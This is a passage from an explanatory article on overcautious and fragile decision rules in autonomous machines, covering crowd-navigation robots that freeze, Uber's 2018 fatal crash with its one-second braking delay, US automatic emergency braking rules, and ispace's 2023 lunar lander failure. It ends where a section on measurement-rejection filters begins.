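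This can happen quickly. Suppose that, in each direction, the robot's estimate of a person's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and its estimate of their velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. After t seconds, the standard deviation of the predicted position is √(0.1² + (0.3t)²) metres. A circle with a radius of two standard deviations has about an 86% chance of containing the person. The table compares the area of these circles with a 20-square-metre floor, the size of the area where Trautman later ran his experiments.

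| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Area of one person's circle | Total for five people, as a share of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 m | 0.13 m² | 3% |
| 1 | 0.32 m | 1.3 m² | 31% |
| 2 | 0.61 m | 4.7 m² | 116% |
| 3 | 0.91 m | 10.3 m² | 258% |
| 5 | 1.50 m | 28.4 m² | 710% |

The circles overlap, so five people don't block the whole floor after two seconds. After five seconds, one person's circle is larger than the floor. The real spread grows faster, because people also speed up, slow down and turn, which this example ignores. A worst-case rule makes a planner avoid everywhere a person might be, which soon leaves it nowhere to go. Trautman's robot had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, so it needed at least 20 seconds to travel six metres.

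The spread in the table fairly describes what the robot knows when it plans. But the robot will look again a fraction of a second later and can change course, so it doesn't need a path that stays safe for 20 seconds without new information. Du Toit and Burdick, whose work Trautman discusses, therefore held each person's predicted spread at the size of the measurement error, as if the later measurements had already come in. In the example, every circle would stay at 0.13 square metres, which is small enough to leave the robot a path through a sparse crowd.

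### Why perfect predictions don't prevent freezing

Trautman argued that capping uncertainty is not enough, because in a dense enough crowd a robot will freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. The robot's planner scores each possible route by its length plus a penalty for collisions. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so the best remaining route gets worse, and past some density no route gets through. Uncertainty about people's paths only adds more places to avoid.

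If four people walk side by side towards a robot in a passage 2.5 metres wide, a planner that extends their paths in straight lines finds no gap, so the robot stops or squeezes along the wall. If the robot moved forward instead, the people would see it coming and edge apart. The straight-line prediction is therefore right only if the robot keeps out of their way. When the robot stops, people have no reason to part, so the prediction comes true and the robot never collects the evidence that would correct its model.

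The argument depends on treating people's paths as fixed whatever the robot does. Trautman's solution was to drop that assumption.

### A model in which people make room

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, such as all the paths a person might take across a room. Trautman used recorded tracks to learn what people's paths look like, then gave each person in view a Gaussian process and the robot another. On their own, these take no account of each other. His *interacting Gaussian processes* multiply them together, along with a factor that makes close encounters improbable. For every pair of people (or a person and the robot) at every time step, the factor is

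1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h is about the closest that two walking people normally come, and α is between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if both are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.87 at twice that distance. A set of paths that includes a collision therefore becomes very improbable, while one in which everybody bends slightly keeps most of its probability.

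The robot randomly draws many sets of paths, each with one path for every person and one for itself, and weights each set by these factors. It picks the most probable set, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the process with new measurements about ten times a second. In the narrow passage, the sets in which everyone walks straight on lose nearly all their weight, and those in which the robot makes a long detour are improbable from the start. In the most probable set, the four people move apart a little and the robot passes between them.

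An extended version, the *multi-goal* model, also estimates where each person is heading, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain.

### The cafeteria trials

Trautman first tried the basic model on ten scenes from a video of people passing through a university doorway. He gave the planner the same start and destination as one of the pedestrians. Its paths averaged about 370 pixels long, compared with 403 for a planner that ignored cooperation and usually went around the outside of the crowd. The people in the video could not react to a simulated robot, but they had made room for the real pedestrian, so the test showed only that the model could anticipate the gap they left.

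The live test took place over about three months in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, mostly during the lunchtime rush. The robot was roughly the shape of a human torso, with a tablet computer for a face and a sun hat to block the overhead lights. It had to travel six metres through the diners, whom three pairs of ceiling cameras tracked. Trautman followed a few metres behind and stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person or object and neither seemed to be avoiding a collision. Those runs counted as unsafe.

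The 488 runs included 80 with a simple reactive planner, which had no separate safety score. The other 408 went as follows:

| Who or what steered | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignored cooperation | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Interacting Gaussian processes | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Multi-goal version | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| People driving by remote control | 85 | 0 |

The planner that ignored cooperation had a better prediction method than the basic cooperative model, because it included people's likely destinations. It also planned around only the single most probable path for each person, which meant treating uncertainty as zero, but it still failed in most runs. When it found no route through the crowd, its excessive caution about people often sent the robot creeping along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough to keep it from hitting the walls.

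The gap between 63% and 19% overstates the multi-goal planner's advantage, because its crowds were generally less dense. When Trautman sorted the runs by density, the four densest groups contained 58 of the 126 runs without cooperation but only 21 of the 108 multi-goal runs. If the multi-goal planner had faced the other planner's mix of crowds and kept its own failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, which is still half the other planner's rate. In the two densest groups, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all five multi-goal runs were unsafe.

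The reactive planner came closest to literally freezing. It drove straight ahead at the highest speed that kept the estimated probability of a collision below 30%, and stopped if no speed qualified. Above about 0.55 people per square metre, it hardly moved until the crowd thinned. Trautman's conclusion that the multi-goal planner performed "comparably with human teleoperators" in dense crowds holds for the time it took, but the human drivers never needed an emergency stop.

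The person who decided when a run had become unsafe had also designed the cooperative planners, and he knew which planner was running. His presence behind the robot may also have affected how people moved. He tried to behave the same way in every run, which helps more with this problem than with any bias in his safety decisions.

### Is it safe to expect people to yield?

The joint model gives the robot no priority, so the robot is as likely to bend its path as people are to bend theirs. If someone keeps walking straight at it, each new measurement lowers the estimated probability that the person will yield, until the most probable set of paths has the robot going around. Trautman reports seeing this happen in the dining hall. Trautman also considered a model in which everyone gives way to the robot, but rejected it as "obnoxious" and dangerous. A robot that relied on people to step aside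 would push through them and hit anyone who didn't notice it.

This defence works only if the robot has time to detect that somebody isn't going to yield. Trautman's robot travelled at 0.3 metres per second, moved three centimetres between plans and could halt almost instantly, so starting forward carried little risk. The risk would be greater with a faster or heavier robot. The details of the model also matter. Trautman tried *reciprocal velocity obstacles*, a method that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions according to a fixed rule. It works well among robots that all follow the rule, but in the dining hall, where tracking was noisy and people didn't follow it, the method was unsafe even with a single pedestrian.

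It is harder to judge whether the cooperative robot was rude, because the trials measured safety and travel time, not how diners felt about it. Signs at the doors had warned them, and many took pictures, so they may have given it more room than they would give a delivery robot they saw every day. But stopping also caused social problems, because people couldn't tell whether a motionless robot had broken down or was waiting for them. The cooperative robot kept turning on the spot while it looked for an opening, which made its intentions easier to understand. One diner responded by shuffling round to stay in front of it, which the researchers came to call the "robot dance".

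### Avoiding the places where robots freeze

A robot can also try to steer clear before the crowd closes in. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that doesn't rely on people yielding. A camera tracks nearby pedestrians, and the software picks out those whose movement will bring them closer to the robot. It predicts where they will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape that contains all those positions. If the robot is about to enter this zone and come too close to someone, it turns by the smallest angle that avoids the zone, passing behind the nearest person where possible.

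In simulation, a pedestrian walked towards the robot and stopped in front of it. Three earlier methods froze in every trial when the pedestrian started three metres away, and in 81% to 100% of trials from four metres. Frozone never froze at either distance. These results cover only one pedestrian, not the crowds that gave the problem its name. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60% of trials, compared with 40% for the best alternative. With five pedestrians moving at random, it succeeded in 60% of trials and one of the alternatives in 70%. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that freezing can't be avoided entirely without human cooperation. *CoMet* (2021) describes Frozone as conservative and unsuitable for crowds denser than one person per square metre. At that density, Frozone switches to a learned policy, a neural network trained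 by trial and error to avoid collisions.

Learned policies can learn to cooperate in training without anyone writing cooperation into the model, but these two early ones did badly on their own. The policy that Frozone used as its backup succeeded in only 10% of the corridor trials, and DenseCAvoid, a policy designed to reduce freezing, succeeded in 20%. Policies have improved since, but it is hard to say by how much. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds neither control the density nor test the robot in crowds denser than those it trained on.

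### A caution setting that adjusts itself

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, left the predictions as they were and adjusted how boldly the robot acts on them. A single number, λ, sets the boldness. After each step, the robot observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

**λ_new = λ_old + η × (ε − loss)**

Here ε is the average loss the designer will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustments. If ε is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095 and each step without any loss raises it by 0.005, so it takes 19 steps without loss to reverse the drop.

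The theorem requires a scale on which a higher λ means bolder action. One sentence in the paper describes the opposite scale, running "from least to most conservative". A robot that used that scale with the rule above would get bolder after every near miss. In the paper's crowd experiment, λ multiplies the penalty for being near people, so a higher value does mean more caution, and the sign of the update has to be reversed. The penalty should go up when the nearest person is closer than the target distance and down when everyone is further away.

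On the scale where high means bold, the guarantee is

average loss over t steps ≤ ε + [(λ_start − λ_safe) / η + K] / t

This assumes that some setting, λ_safe, is cautious enough that whenever λ stays at or below it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals ε + (λ_start − λ_now) / (η × t). The average can therefore exceed the target, ε, by a lot only if λ has fallen a long way, but λ can't fall far below λ_safe because the losses there are too low to push it down further. The proof doesn't depend on the predictions being good or on people moving in any particular way.

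The guarantee is about average loss over the long run. Suppose the target ε is 0.05, η is 0.1, λ starts 1 above the safe setting, and K is 5. The bound on the average loss is 0.20 after 100 steps, four times the target, and 0.065 after 1,000 steps. The average can also stay low despite a serious accident, because one collision with a loss of 1 adds only 0.001 to the average over 1,000 steps.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on drone footage of pedestrians crossing a university campus. A simulated robot had to get through the crowd while keeping an average of at least two metres from the nearest person. The main alternative drew a region around each predicted position and widened the regions whenever a prediction was wrong.

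| Method | Time to reach the goal | Closest approach | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for being near people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Widening regions, three settings | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | Yes, with all three |
| Self-adjusting penalty, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Self-adjusting penalty, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | No |
| Fixed, very high penalty | Never arrived | 2.27 m | No |

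The widening regions reproduced the freezing problem. A wrong prediction about someone far away enlarged the regions everywhere, which sometimes left the robot no path. It then stood still, and sometimes pedestrians in the footage walked into it. Real people would probably have stepped around it, but the pedestrians were recorded and couldn't react to the robot. The self-adjusting penalty avoided freezing by reacting only to how close people actually came.

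The run with η = 50 shows the weakness of targeting an average. The robot stayed an average of 3.3 metres from the nearest person, well above the target, but still had a collision because it adjusted too slowly. All these results come from one scene with the same start and goal.

The method also does not solve the problem Trautman raises. In a crowd of one person per square metre, no setting can keep a robot two metres from everyone, so the assumption behind the guarantee fails. The robot would keep recording losses above the target and become more and more cautious. A designer could choose a smaller distance for dense crowds, but would then be deciding in advance how close to people the robot may go, which is much of what the method was meant to determine.

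### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has sharply reduced collisions but not eliminated delays. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, Mundane (2026) simulated a robot that compares 512 possible movements over the next four seconds. It penalises movements that enter a zone around each pedestrian's predicted position, and the zone stretches further ahead of people who walk faster. The robot never hit anyone in 300 trials, but it failed to reach a goal 14 metres away within the 20-second limit in 7% of trials with one pedestrian, 22% with four and 59% with seven.

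The pedestrians walked in straight lines or circles, and the planner used their exact positions and these same patterns to predict their movements. Its predictions were therefore close to perfect, but it still failed to arrive in most of the crowded trials, as expected from Trautman's argument. The simulated people never made room, so the same planner might do better in a real corridor. The alternative planner in Mundane's study, which treated people as stationary, did much worse, with collisions in 22%, 71% and 82% of trials. Mundane used the same strong penalty throughout, so the results don't show how many timeouts a slightly weaker one would have prevented, or how many collisions it would have caused.

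*EvoPlan* (2026) shows what can happen when a robot keeps going instead. In a simulated factory, its robot passed closer to people as the crowd grew. With 50 pedestrians it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run, although the factory had only one person for every 24 square metres and was far less crowded than the dining hall. Density alone therefore doesn't explain why one robot freezes and another crashes.

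A robot can also use the crowd to make progress, as in *HiCrowd* (2026), where it follows groups of people already moving in a useful direction. The robot froze much less often than the methods it was compared with, which tended to get stuck when a dense flow came towards them, and it worked in a real crowd without retraining. But this approach requires a flow to follow, and steady flows rarely formed in Trautman's dining hall, where people crossed between food counters in all directions.

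Robots can also get stuck with nobody around. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) lists more than a dozen ways this can happen, using a robot on a grid as its example. The robot may keep switching between two equally good routes because tiny changes in its estimates reverse their ranking. It may stand still because waiting scores slightly better than moving every time it plans. Or it may circle in the area it knows and never enter the unmapped space where its goal lies, because its penalty for uncertainty is slightly too high.

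A robot can choose to stand still every time if it never adds up the penalties for delay. Suppose that setting off carries a penalty of 3 and waiting one more moment carries a penalty of 1. A robot that compares only these two numbers will always wait, and after ten moments it has built up a penalty of 10 to avoid a penalty of 3. Howard proposes a penalty for waiting that grows until the robot moves. If it rises by 0.5 each time, it passes 3 at the sixth comparison and the robot sets off. For the robot that switches between routes, Howard suggests committing to a few steps at a time and changing plan only for a clear improvement. In unmapped space, the robot would get a bonus for learning something new. A serious safety risk would override all these rules.

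Howard did not test these remedies. The study simulated only one behaviour in the list, avoidance after a bad experience. A robot that had found poisoned food avoided the squares it associated with that food, which lengthened its route from 10 moves to 12 in one of the two examples shown and from 4 to 5 in the other. These detours are modest, and they don't show how often real robots freeze at the edge of a map. The rule about committing to several steps also needs care in a crowd, because a gap can close before the robot finishes them.

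## The one-second wait in Uber's test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, delayed braking for one second while its software checked whether a hazard was real. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. At 43 mph, a car covers 19 metres in one second, while a robot moving at walking pace can look again before it acts and lose only a few centimetres.

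The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The wait came at the end of a longer failure that began 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car's radar first detected Herzberg.

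### Five seconds of changing labels

The car's records show how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
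| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with no room left to steer around it; braking withheld |
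| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Wait ends; alert sounds; software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed by a few miles per hour in the last two seconds for a right turn at the next junction, but it never braked for Herzberg.

To predict where an object would go, the software labelled it, gave it a likely goal, and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

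Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software usually treated the newly labelled object as stationary. If the label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software relied on the goal and predicted that the object would travel along the next lane. Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg walked about nine metres across the road while the sensors were tracking her, but the software never predicted that she would cross. In Wald's test, the equivalent would be to reset the running total to zero whenever a different explanation became the most likely.

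The software's classification of the object was uncertain, but it predicted the object's path as if the latest label were certain. Until the last second and a half, every label implied that the object would stay out of the car's lane. A planner that allowed for even a small chance of a crossing could have slowed the car without having to classify the object as a vehicle or a bicycle. By the threshold rule for a single decision, a chance of a few per cent would have been enough to justify slowing down.

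Even a correct label might not have solved the problem, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted from Herzberg's movement that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. Uber could have foreseen this gap, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training course covered such crossings.

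### Action suppression

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a *jerk* (how quickly the braking builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it withheld braking for one second. Uber called this delay *action suppression*.

The one-second wait gave the software time to verify the hazard and calculate another path, and gave the operator time to take control. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the wait because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

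The car did not alert the operator when the one-second wait began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* described the alert as simultaneous with the start of suppression, but the NTSB's final report clearly places it at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact.

If the hazard was still there after one second, the software calculated whether braking within its two limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake at the maximum allowed force just to make a collision less severe.

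These rules made hard braking for a real emergency almost impossible. By Uber's definition, a situation was an emergency only if the car could not avoid the obstacle by braking within the limits. If the car could still avoid it that way after waiting one second, it could also have done so before the wait, so there had been no emergency. After an emergency wait, the software could therefore brake hard only if conditions had improved, such as a person stepping back or a new measurement showing more room. If a real hazard stayed in the car's path, the car made a sound and slowed gradually.

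When the one-second wait began in Tempe, the car needed to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. When the wait ended, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg and would have needed to decelerate at about 46 m/s², roughly five times what its tyres could deliver.

Waiting to verify a danger can be reasonable, since longer waits before treatment helped patients with implanted defibrillators. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are common. It objected to combining the wait with a design that didn't brake when a crash was unavoidable. The threshold rule supports this objection. Braking that prevents only part of the harm requires a higher probability of danger, but Uber's software gave partial prevention no value even when it rated the danger as certain.

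### What braking could have done

The recorded speeds imply that the car travelled about 22.3 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. Its speed when suppression began was 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, its speed at the point of impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph

The jerk limit changes this result considerably. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but the car covers the 22.3 metres to Herzberg in about 1.23 seconds. After t seconds it has lost 2.5 × t² m/s of speed, so it has slowed by only 3.8 m/s when it hits her at about 35 mph.

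The table compares several responses. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing down moderately removes a lot of energy.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Energy compared with the real crash |
|---|---|---|
| Actual response: no braking for one second | 39 mph | 100% |
| Braking builds up at 5 m/s³, the limit in 2018 | 35 mph | 79% |
| Braking builds up at 20 m/s³, Uber's later limit | 23 mph | 36% |
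| Braking at 7 m/s² immediately | 17 mph | 20% |
| Braking at 9 m/s² immediately, close to what police measured on that road | Stops one or two metres short | 0% |

These figures are idealised. Real brakes take time to respond, and a lag of a tenth of a second would use up the margin in the last row. The calculations also start from zero braking, although the car was already slowing for its turn. If the braking had built up from that existing deceleration, the 35 mph in the second row would be about 30 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² would also have delayed the car's arrival at the crossing point by about 0.4 seconds, in which time Herzberg would have walked perhaps another 0.7 metres.

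Changing only one of the two rules would have achieved very little. Without the wait, the software would still have found that it couldn't avoid the crash within its limits, so it would have sounded the alert a second earlier and slowed down gradually. If Uber had kept the wait but allowed braking to soften a crash, the car would have braked for only 0.2 seconds, lowering the impact speed by about 2 mph at most. Removing both rules would have lowered the impact speed to 35 mph, and lowering it much further would also have required a looser jerk limit.

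None of these emergency rules would have mattered if the car had acted earlier. Within its 2018 limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph, and it was that far from Herzberg about 2.2 seconds before impact. The radar had detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. Even moderate braking of 3 m/s², starting 4.2 seconds before impact, would have stopped the car more than ten metres short of her. The time lost while the software kept changing its labels therefore mattered more than the one-second wait.

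Uber couldn't simply have programmed the car to brake moderately for every unidentified object in the next lane, because it would have braked constantly in ordinary traffic. But this object was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane, and the software had discarded the positions that showed this movement.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted. Uber's software disabled it whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

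Volvo later simulated how the standard car would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The standard system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no help from a driver, it avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car sometimes avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

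The standard system started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency, so most of the difference in outcome comes from what each system did after recognising the danger. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed ideal sensors, which improved the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car again either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

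### The distracted operator

The NTSB judged that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. According to records, the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she had put it, including about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

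The NTSB listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. It also criticised Uber for not adequately guarding against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine closely because it rarely fails. The other contributing causes were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

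Action suppression does not appear by name in this list, although a separate finding is that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous. Uber's design depended on the operator at the moment when she had the least time, though an investigator can reasonably single her out because she was the last safeguard and had a clear view. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, so her reaction took almost as long as the suppression period. An alert at the start of that period would have come only about 0.2 seconds before she looked up anyway. One second was enough time for a person already watching, with hands and feet in position, but not for someone who first had to find out what was wrong.

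Uber had also made that inattention more likely. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, after installing a tablet that made it easier to record events during a drive. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018. By then it had gradually shortened and then removed the suppression period. The software could now brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The software also kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and took into account that pedestrians might cross mid-block. Uber put a second person back in the car, added a system that detected when the driver looked away, and worked with Volvo so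 that the car's standard emergency braking could stay on.

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The software correctly classified Herzberg from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But because the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, it would have avoided this crash even with the suppression rule still in place.

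Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed action suppression, the one-second wait, which suggests that the wait had been preventing few false alarms. But that evidence comes from a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where the cars drove at no more than 25 mph. A car needs much less distance to stop at that speed, so fewer objects come close enough to trigger an emergency. Uber had also improved the software's predictions by then. The result therefore doesn't show how the old software would have behaved without the wait at 45 mph.

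### When cars brake for nothing

Uber's concern about false alarms was legitimate. When a car brakes hard for no visible reason, the driver behind may not stop in time. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, and drivers also rear-end cars that brake for good reason.

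Drivers of ordinary cars call needless automatic braking *phantom braking*. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints in nine months. It opened another that month into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of how often phantom braking happens, because many drivers never report it and some may mistake a justified stop for a needless one.

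Even a good system can easily make more needless stops than necessary ones, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets an emergency once every 100,000 miles and brakes hard for nothing once every 10,000 miles. Then 10 of every 11 hard stops are false alarms. The system is still worth having if a missed emergency does more than ten times as much harm as a needless stop.

### The US automatic braking rule

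In 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that sets minimum standards for automatic emergency braking in all new cars and light trucks. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and reduce 24,321 injuries a year. In every test run, a car must warn the driver and then brake without touching a stopped or slower vehicle ahead, or a pedestrian dummy. The pedestrian tests take place in both daylight and darkness.

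The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes only two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives at 50 mph towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover roadworks, which reflects radar strongly but is safe to drive over. In the other, the car passes between two vehicles that are not in its way. In both tests, any automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking, so a car can brake noticeably for a harmless plate and still pass.

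NHTSA calls the two tests a baseline that is "by no means comprehensive". It expects manufacturers to prevent other false alarms themselves, because customers dislike them and excessive false braking could count as a safety defect that the manufacturer would have to fix. The rule also bars manufacturers from letting most drivers switch the system off, so an owner whose car brakes for no reason can do little except complain.

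Carmakers argued that the ban on any contact would cause more false alarms. One of them, FCA, said it would force systems to decide early, when the evidence is weaker. An industry group, the Alliance, proposed requiring cars to avoid pedestrians completely only up to 30 km/h (19 mph). Above that speed, a car could pass the test if it slowed enough to hit the dummy at no more than 25 km/h (16 mph). The Alliance said this would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10% and give systems more certainty before they brake. Uber's software had also delayed braking to gain certainty, but it gave up braking once a crash became unavoidable, whereas the Alliance's proposal still required cars to slow down a lot.

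NHTSA rejected the proposal, saying that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed. It also disputed that avoiding more collisions has to mean more false alarms. Honda had given the example of a road that curves left with a car parked on the right, so the parked car briefly appears to be straight ahead. NHTSA replied that a system that can detect the shape of the road wouldn't brake, and that the system receives more data as it approaches the car.

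In 2023, however, few cars were close to the standard. NHTSA tested six models from that year, and at least one met every pedestrian requirement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that rates cars, told NHTSA that in the Institute's tests only 33 of 194 systems had avoided the dummy in every daytime trial, and only 12 of 114 in every night trial. Manufacturers had built many of these systems to meet lower standards, so the results show how much they still had to improve rather than what they could achieve.

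As of December 2026, the rule still stands, but no manufacturer has to comply yet. A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a review by the law firm Nelson Mullins. On 24 November 2026, the regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The change is not final, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests it is. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is formally published. NHTSA said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected and that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto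 Safety calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

The proposal would not remove automatic braking from new cars. On 2 December 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* that 20 manufacturers had met a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. But the pledge's performance requirements are much weaker than the rule's and cover only low speeds. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which could help it judge whether two false-alarm tests are enough.

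## The Moon lander that rejected a correct altitude reading, 2023

Caution delayed braking in the Tempe crash, and it can also make a machine discard the measurement it most needs. On 26 April 2023, Tokyo time, a lander from the Japanese company ispace was close to making the first successful private Moon landing. Its laser rangefinder was correctly measuring the distance to the ground, but the software classified the sensor as faulty and stopped using it. The lander descended slowly about five kilometres above the surface until its fuel ran out.

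### Five kilometres too high

According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander began its descent at 00:40 from an altitude of about 100 kilometres and was due to land at about 1:43. It tracked its altitude in two ways. A rangefinder measured the distance to the ground, and an inertial measurement unit sensed the craft's accelerations, from which the software calculated how far it had moved. SpaceNews reports that the two altitudes had converged before the lander reached Atlas, its target crater. When it crossed the rim, the ground below dropped by about three kilometres, and the measured altitude jumped by the same amount while the calculated altitude did not.

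The software treated the sensor as faulty and blocked its altitude data from then on. Using its own estimate instead, it slowed the lander to less than 1 m/s in an upright position, as planned. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about five kilometres above the surface. ispace does not explain why the error was five kilometres when the rim accounts for only three. Part of the reason may be that inertial estimates drift when nothing corrects them.

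A slow descent uses a lot of fuel, even though it looks cautious. Holding a lander up against lunar gravity for one minute takes as much fuel as changing its speed by about 97 m/s, and at 1 m/s this lander would have needed 83 minutes to descend five kilometres. When the fuel ran out, the lander fell and hit the ground at more than 100 m/s. That is consistent with a fall from five kilometres, which would take about 79 seconds and end at 127 m/s.

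ispace had included the rejection rule deliberately. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said the aim was "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The danger was real, because a broken rangefinder that added three kilometres to the altitude could have made the lander brake too late. Since either mistake would destroy the lander, the costs were about equal, and the threshold rule for a single decision gives 50%. The software should have rejected the rangefinder only if a broken sensor was the likelier explanation. On a route that crossed a three-kilometre cliff, the cliff was much likelier.

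The rule did not allow for the cliff because ispace had originally planned to land at Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace moved the landing to Atlas after completing the lander's critical design review in February 2021, to get more value from the mission for itself and its customers. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, dates the choice to about a month before the December 2022 launch, while Pultarova (2023), in *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*, dates it to several months before. ispace ran many landing simulations but concluded that they had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route. The American engineering company Draper developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

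### How a filter rejects a measurement

ispace has not published its algorithm. The method described here is the standard one, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

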